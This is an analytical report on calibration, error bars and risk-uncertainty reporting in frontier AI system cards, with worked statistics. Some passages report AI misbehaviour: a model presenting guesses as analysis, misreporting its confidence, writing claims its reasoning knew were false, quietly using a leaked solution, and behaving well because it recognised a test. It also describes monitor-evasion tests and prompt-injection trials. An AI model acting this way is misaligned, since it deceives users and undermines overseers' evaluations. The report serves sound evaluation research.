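# Should disclosures about frontier AI models include calibration and uncertainty reporting?

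## Calibration, error bars and the documents that report them

With each major release, developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, publish a long document describing what the model can do, how they tested it, which dangers they looked for and what safeguards they added. Much of this is uncertain. A test of a few hundred questions gives only an estimate of a model's skill, and a company that concludes its model cannot help build a weapon may be wrong. The model's answers are uncertain too, and users often have little more than the tone of an answer to judge it by. Statisticians have standard ways to express some of these uncertainties, but developers use them unevenly. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to prescribe what release documents must contain.

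### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a standard document that describes a model's intended use, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a record of one to two pages to accompany any released model. Their nine suggested sections run from basic details, such as the developer and the version, to ethical considerations and caveats. They wrote sample cards for two narrow models, one that detected smiles in photographs and one that scored how toxic a comment was. They asked for confidence intervals "when possible", with an account of how the developer had computed them, and put 95% intervals on the smile detector's error rates. Their suggested contents do not include calibration.

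*Model Cards for Model Reporting* proposed cards meant for engineers choosing a model, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, and people affected by a model's decisions. Five years later, IAPP's *5 things to know about AI model cards*, an explainer for privacy professionals, concluded that the cards mostly suit developers and researchers, and that explaining models to end users remained an unsolved problem. A calibration figure would have the same mixed audience.

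A system card is a longer document, released with a model, in which the developer reports capability and safety tests of the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model that the company offers with two levels of safeguards, has more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, from weapons risks to coding skill. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house and brought in outside evaluators for others, so most of the evidence comes from the company selling the model. The company also issues risk reports on a separate schedule, each covering all its models. Anthropic (2026) posts short summaries of its system cards on a web page.

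People use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September document, calls it a "200+ page model card" and refers to system cards a few lines later. The documents also go out of date quickly. By November, Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the next version's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

A release document could report three different things as uncertainty, and a figure for one cannot replace a figure for another.

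Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a model answers several hundred questions about tax law and gives 100 of those answers a confidence of 80%. If 80 of the 100 are right, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 55 are right, it is overconfident, and a user who relies on the 80% figure could file incorrect tax returns.

Statistical error is a property of the test, because a score depends partly on which questions are asked. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right might have got 65 or 76 right on another 100 of the same kind. An error bar, usually a 95% confidence interval, shows the size of this variation.

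A risk judgement is a developer's conclusion that a model does or does not pose a given danger or cross a given threshold, so the uncertainty in it is the developer's. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts whom a team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses graded words, calling it "very unlikely" that the company's models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to detect. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

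Error bars on a test score are easily confused with evidence about a model's calibration. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that the model must answer without looking anything up. Each reply counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention, in which the model declines to answer because it does not know. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. An answer therefore raises the score on average only if its chance of being right is above one half, and a model does better if it abstains when its chance is lower. This makes the score a rough test of whether the model's confidence tracks its knowledge, but nobody can compute calibration from the replies because they include no probabilities. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below its predecessor, "within error bars". Those error bars describe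 the statistical error of the score, not how well the model knows when it is guessing.

### Measuring calibration

A language model's confidence can come from the probability that it assigns internally to an answer, or from stated confidence, a probability that it writes out when asked how sure it is. The mathematics is the same for both. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

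$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. In words: among all answers with confidence $p$, the share of correct ones is $p$.

No finite test can check this at every value of $p$. Evaluators usually sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and compute the accuracy, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, of each bin $B_m$. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so readers cannot tell whether a large gap is based on a handful of answers or thousands.

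The expected calibration error (ECE) deals with that by weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

with $n$ the total number of answers. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and zero is the best value, although the result depends on how one draws the bins. For high-risk uses Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, which is simply the largest gap in any bin.

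They used these tools to compare an old five-layer image classifier with a modern one of 110 layers. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The new network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later reported that some newer families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Accuracy is therefore not a reliable guide to calibration, which has to be measured for each model. Reliability diagrams and the ECE are still commonly used to do this. The review of metrics in *VOLTA* (2026) starts with them before it turns to variants, such as diagrams with error bars and a measure that needs no bins.

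The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, needs no bins either. It is the mean squared difference between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, while one given with 60% confidence scores 0.36. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives the lowest expected score, so there is nothing to gain from reporting a higher or lower figure.

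The Brier score rewards more than calibration, and one can separate what it rewards. Let $n_k$ answers share the confidence $p_k$, let $\bar{o}_k$ be the accuracy among them, and let $\bar{o}$ be the accuracy over the whole test. Then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(p_k - \bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{base uncertainty}}.$$

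Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, so a perfectly calibrated model has a reliability of zero. Resolution measures how far the probabilities separate cases that turn out differently, and higher resolution lowers the score. Base uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is largest when a model gets half the questions right.

### Two models with the same accuracy

A hypothetical model, A, answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of its answers with 90% confidence and gets 40 of those right. It gives the other 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 points in the first half and matches it in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Reliability is 0.5 × 0.10² = 0.005. The two halves have accuracies of 80% and 60%, each 10 points from the overall 70%, so resolution is 0.10² = 0.010. Base uncertainty is 0.7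 × 0.3 = 0.210.

Model B also gets 70 of the 100 right, but attaches a confidence of 70% to every answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 70 | 70 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.005 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.010 | 0 |
| Base uncertainty | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 |

Model B has a perfect ECE but is less informative than model A. A user with time to check only 50 of the 100 answers could check the 50 that model A gave 60% confidence and find 20 of the 30 errors. Model B's confidence scores don't indicate which answers to check, so the user would have to pick 50 at random and would find about 15 errors. Model A has the better Brier score because its resolution outweighs its small calibration penalty. A disclosure rule that required only the ECE would favour model B, and a developer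 could approach a perfect value by having the model attach its average accuracy to every answer.

### The error bar on a test result

Neither the table nor the ECE shows how far the 70% itself is from the truth. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, and asks how well the score on the draw estimates the score on the pool. For answers that are simply right or wrong, with a share $\bar{s}$ right out of $n$, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval are

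$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}, \qquad \text{CI}_{95\%} = \bar{s} \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}.$$

For models A and B the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points, and the error bar is about plus or minus 9 points. Their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Halving the error bar takes four times as many questions.

Calibration figures also have statistical error. On the 100 questions in this invented example, model A's Brier score has a standard error of about 0.024, nearly five times the difference between A and B in the table. With real models, nobody could be confident of A's advantage without a far larger test.

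The simple formula assumes that the questions are independent, and in many tests they are not. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may miss many questions together. When Miller accounted for this using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP was three times as large as the simple formula gives. On a mathematics test that repeats the same questions in many languages, it nearly doubled. If a rule required error bars without specifying how to calculate them, a developer could report the narrower ones.

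A comparison between two models needs its own error bar, calculated for the difference between their scores. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model beats another by 3.1 points on a coding test of 164 tasks, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from a lead of 7.2 points to a deficit of 1.0, so the lead may be due to chance. A lead of 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics questions is unlikely to be. Comparing the two models question by question narrows the interval without further testing, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Asking each question several times also helps, but only up to a limit, because it reduces the chance variation in a model's replies and not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In November 2024, Miller wrote that error bars were "noticeably absent" from ordinary question-and-answer tests, with Meta's report on its Llama 3 models as a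 recent exception.

### What a rule would have to settle

There is no comparable formula for the uncertainty in a risk judgement. A standard error is calculated from many questions drawn from one pool, whereas a developer decides only once whether a given model crosses a weapons threshold, and hopes never to observe the outcome. The developer can still express doubt by using words for different degrees of confidence, giving a probability, or naming the evidence that would change its judgement, but readers have far less to check these statements against.

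Calibration of a model's answers, statistical error in its test results and the developer's uncertainty about risk each need separate consideration. For each, the report asks whether developers should disclose it and, if so, in what form, including which metric to use, on which questions, by whose method, and whether to report in numbers or words. It also asks whether the law should mandate disclosure or leave it to voluntary practice and technical standards. The answers may differ across the three. A legislature could require developers to print a standard error beside every score, which takes little more than a line of arithmetic, and still let them decide whether to put a number on the chance of a catastrophe.

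## OpenAI's reports since the GPT-4 calibration plot

OpenAI has already published the kind of figure that a calibration rule might require. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two reliability diagrams for GPT-4, then its flagship model. One shows the model after pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The other shows it after post-training, in which OpenAI turned that predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people preferred. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

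### How OpenAI read GPT-4's confidence

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the letters A, B, C and D.

For the diagrams and the ECE, OpenAI counted all four letters for every question, including the three to which the model gave lower probabilities. This tends to give a smaller ECE than counting only the model's top answer. Suppose a model always puts 91% on one letter and 3% on each of the others, but its top answer is right 79% of the time and each of the others 7%. The top answer is off by 12 points and the others by 4 points each. The average over all four is 6 points, half the gap for a user who reads only the top answer. Anyone comparing GPT-4's 0.074 with another developer's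 ECE would need to know which method each company used. OpenAI's caption describes the questions only as a subset of MMLU, and neither ECE has an error bar.

The plot showed something that accuracy scores would have missed, because the two versions of GPT-4 performed equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI gave them.

### Why post-training can damage calibration

Pretraining pushes a model towards calibrated probabilities because of how its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is defined. The loss on a piece of text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Take a simplified question with two options, A and B, of a type where B is right 70% of the time. If the model gives B a probability $q$, its expected loss is

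$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. As with the Brier score, the best the model can do is to match the true frequency. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general version of the argument. If a model puts too much or too little total probability on the outputs it considers likely, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, so a well-trained base model should have little error of this kind. They reprint the GPT-4 plot as evidence.

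Reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, has a different objective. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, the expected reward in the same example is

$$R(q) = 0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The model does best by choosing B every time. Its token probability for B then approaches 100%, although B is still right only 70% of the time.

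The year before the GPT-4 report, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) described this collapse towards the most rewarded behaviour. The researchers raised the model's temperature setting to 2.5, which flattened its probabilities. This change alone largely fixed calibration on several tests, which suggests that reinforcement learning had exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. They cautioned that more intensive training might do damage that adjusting the temperature could not undo.

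The kind of post-training also matters. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the open model Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained to imitate example answers, and one also trained on preferences between answers. The third was significantly miscalibrated, more so than the other two. Unlike preference training, imitation training uses the same type of loss as pretraining. A developer therefore cannot assume that the calibration of its base model, or of an earlier release, carries over to the product it sells.

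The problem also affects confidence that a model states in words. Developers often use a reward model, a program trained to predict human preferences, to score answers during reinforcement learning. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality, so training with them teaches a model to overstate its certainty.

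### Stated confidence in SimpleQA

Token probabilities are convenient when the answer is a single letter, but in ordinary text a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, which spreads the probability across all of them. OpenAI researchers tried two other approaches the following year. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that does not change over time. For one approach, the researchers asked four OpenAI models for a best guess and a percentage confidence, then plotted stated confidence against accuracy. Accuracy rose with confidence, but all the models were overconfident. The larger models were better calibrated than their smaller counterparts.

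OpenAI's researchers also asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence. By this measure, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was well calibrated, since an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being right. When asked to state its confidence as a percentage, the same model gave figures that were too high. A company that can choose between the two methods could publish whichever curve looks better. An ordinary user asks a question only once, so they wouldn't see how often the model gives the same answer.

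The choice of questions may make these models look worse than they would in ordinary use. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one of four OpenAI model replies got wrong. Selecting questions that related models failed on lowers accuracy, but it may not lower a model's confidence by as much. Wei and colleagues also leave open whether results on short questions carry over to long answers with dozens of factual claims.

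SimpleQA grades replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and models differed widely in how often they declined to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined only 1% of the questions, getting 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35%, getting 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o therefore scores higher on accuracy despite giving far more false answers. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* notes that the company's o1 models declined more often than its GPT-4o models, and suggests that reasoning may help a model recognise when it does not know the answer.

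### The case against accuracy-only scoring

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of scoring tests rewards guessing. If a model has a chance $p$ of answering a question correctly, accuracy scoring gives an answer $p$ points on average and "I don't know" none, so guessing scores better however small $p$ is. A model that invents a birthday for a stranger will be right about once in 365 attempts, so it still scores higher on average than a model that abstains. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scoring guide might still place an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer containing invented facts.

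Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$ points, the expected score for answering is

$$p - k(1-p),$$

which is above zero only if $p > k/(1+k)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, one sets $k/(1+k) = t$ and solves for the penalty:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

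For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) A model should then answer at 80% confidence, where its expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, and abstain at 60%, where answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6. A 50% threshold needs a penalty of 1 point, as in the net score of AA-Omniscience. A 90% threshold needs a penalty of 9, which Wei and colleagues had already suggested as an option for SimpleQA.

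Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into each question's instructions. An evaluator could then repeat a test at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains when it should. They call this behavioural calibration. It does not require the model to state a probability, and it works for answers that can be phrased in many ways. They also want it added to the main benchmarks, such as the coding test SWE-bench. They expect a separate hallucination test to have little influence while dozens of better-known tests reward guessing. They support the proposal with this reasoning and the survey of benchmarks, but they did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it hallucinated less.

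A well-calibrated model can still make many errors. In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated base model must make mistakes on facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training can reduce these errors by teaching the model to abstain, so the abstention rate is useful to know alongside any calibration figure.

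OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, illustrates the argument with SimpleQA results from the GPT-5 system card. The small reasoning model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Its predecessor o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The table below applies the penalties to those results and gives the scores in points per 100 questions.

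| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence threshold | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

The older model scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.04 points, so the newer model is better for anyone who thinks a false answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a correct one does good. The newer model also seems to choose well which questions to skip. If it had known about as much as o4-mini and skipped questions at random, it would have got about 12% right instead of 22%.

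Even so, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on fewer than half of the questions it answered. With a penalty of 1 point or more per error, a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would score higher than both models. This does not prove that gpt-5-thinking-mini misjudges its own knowledge, since nobody had told it that it would lose points for errors, and it might have abstained more if they had.

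### What OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6

In its post, OpenAI complained that "accuracy-only scoreboards dominate leaderboards and model cards". Its own later cards have not adopted the remedy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) covers topics including disallowed content, jailbreaks, health advice, bias and dangerous capabilities. Its evaluations include no calibration curve, abstention rate or hallucination test.

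OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), which covers a family of three models, has a section on hallucinations but again lists no evaluations of calibration or abstention. Using conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, OpenAI measured how often the new models' replies contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. The largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. OpenAI cautions that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination and do not represent normal use. The second measure also has a selection effect. If some of the flagged errors were GPT-5.5's own, a new model would probably repeat fewer of them even if it made just as many errors overall.

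A hallucination rate of this kind does not measure calibration, because it ignores how confident the model was. Two models that each make an error in 10 of 100 replies have the same hallucination rate, even if one expresses doubt in all 10 cases and in few others, while the other always sounds certain. Only the first gives users a warning. A model can also lower its rate by answering fewer questions. One that replied "I don't know" to every question would make no factual errors, so without an abstention rate readers cannot tell whether an improvement came from more knowledge or fewer answers.

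GPT-5.6's card does report one figure on how the model expresses doubt. OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol writing the final reply, and used an automated judge to look for several kinds of misbehaviour, including "concealed uncertainty". This was 10% less common than in the same test with GPT-5.5. Judging by its name, the category covers replies that hide a doubt the model had. If so, it would miss the worst form of miscalibration, in which a model is wrong and has no doubts.

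OpenAI is more careful about statistical error in the GPT-5.6 card than in the GPT-5.4 card. In the GPT-5.4 card, published in March, it called some differences statistically significant without describing the test. In the July card for GPT-5.6, it named the test and the significance level (0.1) it used for the replayed conversations, and disclosed that it had not corrected for multiple comparisons. At that level, up to about one in ten categories with no real change will appear to have changed, so the 10% fall in concealed uncertainty is weak evidence on its own. OpenAI also checked its method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with that model's real conversations. For the misbehaviour categories, the simulated and actual rates differed by a median factor of 1.5. OpenAI compares one simulation with another to cancel out errors common to both. It could not check the forecasts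 in the GPT-5.5 card because it had since changed the method, but it said it would prioritise such checks in future cards.

Elsewhere in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that some of its error bars may be misleading. They come from a test of whether a second model, the monitor, can detect misbehaviour by reading the first model's reasoning. OpenAI calculates the error bars by bootstrapping, which means recomputing a score on many random resamples of the data. For one type of misbehaviour, each GPT-5.6 Sol result depends on only two to five cases. If the monitor misses every case, every resample also gives a score of zero, so the error bar has zero width despite the small number of cases. That error bar would still satisfy a rule requiring one on every score.

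The GPT-5.4 card shows how much a missing error bar can matter. OpenAI tested the model's hacking skills on 15 simulated networks and reported a pass rate of 73.33%, which it called a step down from GPT-5.3-Codex's 80%. The difference is one network, 11 passes against 12. The simple standard error formula gives an error bar of about plus or minus 22 points on the lower score, and even that is rough with so few scenarios.

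The same card includes a test of practical biology knowledge on which GPT-5.4 Thinking beats the experts' consensus score of 80% only if refusals count as successes. Otherwise, it falls below that score. OpenAI reports both versions to avoid underestimating what the model can do. A penalty for wrong answers would suit this test badly, because the test is meant to find the most that a model could contribute to a weapon, and the penalty could make a cautious model look less capable than it is. The scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose makes more sense for tests of how useful and reliable a model is to ordinary users.

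OpenAI states its risk judgements in words. It could not be certain that GPT-5.4 Thinking had "High" cyber capability, but treated the model as if it did because the model had met the threshold on each of three tests and OpenAI could not rule out that capability. OpenAI did not say how likely it thought this was, but readers learn which way it resolved the doubt and on what evidence, which a probability alone would not tell them.

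OpenAI has changed how it scores a benchmark when the usual method rewards the wrong behaviour. Long answers tend to score better on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical replies for clinicians, so in the GPT-5.6 card OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. This lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 64.1 to 60.5, and OpenAI reports both figures. It could report a factual test in the same way, with the plain accuracy beside a score that penalises wrong answers. OpenAI does not tell the models about the length penalty, but it would need to tell them the penalty for wrong answers, because a model can only weigh up whether to answer if it knows that penalty.

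## Anthropic's system cards and risk reports of 2026

Anthropic already publishes a factual accuracy score that penalises wrong answers. Its system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 report the net score on AA-Omniscience, which is correct minus incorrect answers. A second chart splits the replies into correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. In September Anthropic reported a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1. The model abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, so the net score hardly changed.

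### How a net score can hide extra errors

Suppose an older and a newer model each face the same 100 questions.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 70 |
| Incorrect | 10 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 10 |
| Net score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of its answers that are correct | 86% | 78% |

The newer model attempts 20 more questions and gives 10 more correct answers and 10 more wrong ones, so its net score stays the same while its wrong answers double. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalized. At the 75% threshold, where each error subtracts 3 points, the older model scores 30 points and the newer one 10.

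Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, had a net score of 0.49, higher than that of Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, its accuracy was 11% higher and its hallucination rate 6% higher. If those are percentage points, Opus 5 gave 11 more correct answers and 6 more false ones per 100 questions. The two models would then score equally if each false answer lost 11/6, or about 1.8, times as many points as a correct answer earned. Anyone who thinks a false answer does twice as much harm as a correct one does good would have been better off with Opus 4.8. Readers can work this out only because Anthropic publishes the breakdown as well as the net score.

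Neither card's section on honesty and hallucinations includes a reliability diagram or an expected calibration error (ECE).

### Confident answers from an unsure model

Anthropic reported in the summary of the Opus 5 system card that it had found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. The evidence comes mostly from reinforcement learning. Automated tools summarised about 1.5 million training episodes, Claude models read roughly 400 transcripts in full, and a human checked the noteworthy claims. The clearest worrying pattern was that the model gave final answers with more confidence than its reasoning supported, usually in mathematics.

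In one episode, Opus 5 had to solve a cube-folding puzzle. It wrote in its private reasoning that the typical answer to such puzzles is B, and that without a clearer picture it would go with B. It then presented this guess to the user as analysis, saying that only one option kept the diagonals consistent when the cube was folded. In another episode, the model had to estimate how likely some code was to compile. It settled on 0.85 several times in its reasoning, then reported 0.82 without explanation. The gap is small, but it shows that the probability the model reports can differ from the one it reached in its reasoning.

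A calibration test could miss the failure in the cube problem, because evaluators measure stated confidence by asking for it. If asked how sure it was of B, Opus 5 might have said 30%, and a reliability diagram built from such replies could look excellent. Ordinary users rarely ask, so they would still read a confident explanation. A disclosure rule aimed at this failure would need to require a test of how models express doubt unprompted.

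Anthropic seems to have had figures on Opus 5's overconfidence. It had Mythos 5 compare a near-final draft of the card's alignment section with internal discussions and records. According to Mythos 5's review, the draft understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and revised the text. The published account of the pilot still gives no figures for the problem, reporting only that internal and external users complained of overconfident claims, some based on fabricated data. A duty to disclose would impose little burden in such a case, because the company has already taken the measurements. Anthropic says it plans to develop new metrics for overconfidence.

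The card includes a test called "Overconfidence", on which Opus 5 achieves nearly the maximum score. The test measures only whether the model checks the documentation for an unfamiliar software tool before running anything, after a teammate shows it a faulty command and asks it to do something similar. This result would satisfy a rule requiring developers to report "a test of overconfidence", even though the same card describes overconfidence as a recurring complaint.

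### Error bars on the safety tests

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of tests. The broadest of its alignment tests is an automated behavioural audit. To audit Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which an investigator model probed it in simulated scenarios. A judge model then scored each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Anthropic charts the scores with 95% intervals. It advises readers to use the scores mainly to compare models, because the absolute values depend on which scenarios it chose.

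The sessions are not all independent. They draw on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, and two investigator models each ran the conversation scenarios once. Two sessions on the same scenario tend to have similar results, as do DROP questions about the same passage. The captions do not indicate whether the intervals account for this. If they don't, and the paired sessions always had the same result, the correct intervals would be about 40% wider.

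SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. It has 24 tasks, with several attempts at each. Anthropic calculates its error bars by resampling the attempts, so they show how the result might vary if it ran the same 24 tasks again, but not how it might vary with different tasks. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic notes that the successes came from only a few tasks, so the choice of tasks could matter a great deal.

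MASK tests honesty by measuring whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when a user or a developer's instructions push it to. Anthropic reports both an interval and the sample size of 904 prompts, for which the simple formula gives an error bar of at most 3.3 points either way. Mythos 5.1 contradicted its beliefs more often than most recent Claude models. For example, it wrote that the moon landing was faked while its reasoning recognised the claim as false. A perfectly calibrated model could fail MASK by knowing the truth and writing something else.

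Other results are harder to interpret. In one coding test, Anthropic left the solution in the files. When Mythos 5.1 found it, the model used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Anthropic warns that several of the differences from other models are not statistically significant because the sample is small, but neither the text nor the captions give the sample size. The card also describes the AA-Omniscience result as "within error bars" without stating their width.

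One table in the Opus 5 card has no intervals. It covers attacks in which professional testers tried to hijack the model through content it encountered while browsing the web, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The figures below are for models with extended thinking and no safeguards. The last column applies the simple formula to the share of scenarios.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a successful attack | Share of scenarios, with error bar |
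|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 8.5% ± 4.8 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 7.0% ± 4.4 points |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 55.0% ± 8.6 points |

Opus 5 looks four times as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 when results are counted by attempt, but counting by scenario gives a difference of only two out of 129, which could easily be chance. The gap between either model and Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance. Anthropic highlights the best scores in each column and says that the highlighting ignores the margin of error.

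With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted every attack in all 129 scenarios. Here too the simple formula gives an error bar of zero width. A better method is to find the highest true success rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of seeing no successes. If the rate per scenario is $p$, the chance of no successes in 129 scenarios is $(1-p)^{129}$, which falls to 5% at $p \approx 0.023$. The result is therefore compatible with a successful attack in about one scenario in 43, even before allowing for attackers who invent new methods.

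Rare behaviour causes the same problem on a larger scale. If a model misbehaved once in 100,000 sessions, an audit of 4,100 sessions would have only a 4% chance of including such a session. Anthropic also checks whether a model could exploit this by deliberately misbehaving very rarely. It told models to take a harmless action 1% of the time. They took it occasionally when they were given a random string, or told to generate one and use it to decide, but never did otherwise.

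### When the model recognises the test

In one audit scenario, an early version of Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It refused to make major life decisions for the user and kept suggesting that the user turn to other people and a therapist. Anthropic then examined the conversation with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The resulting text described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the model would behave as well with a real user.

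cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws on figures from the system card for the next version, Mythos 5.2. A judge model used similar readouts to score transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model being tested internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connected this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema credits Anthropic with measuring how common test awareness is, but objects that the card offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of its effect on behaviour.

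An error bar does not account for a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. Suppose an audit of 4,100 sessions finds serious misbehaviour in 4% of them. The simple formula gives an error bar of plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. Suppose also that the model recognised the test in 43% of the sessions and behaved well for that reason, so all the misbehaviour occurred in the other 57%. The rate in those sessions is 4/57, or 7%. If the model misbehaved at that rate in real use, the true rate would be 3 points above the reported one, a gap five times the 0.6-point margin. Running more sessions would narrow the error bar but would not correct the reported rate.

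Safety tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose shifted success rates substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. The models with the largest gaps also most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. OpenAI has started to track this gap directly, so a developer can at least try to estimate the effect.

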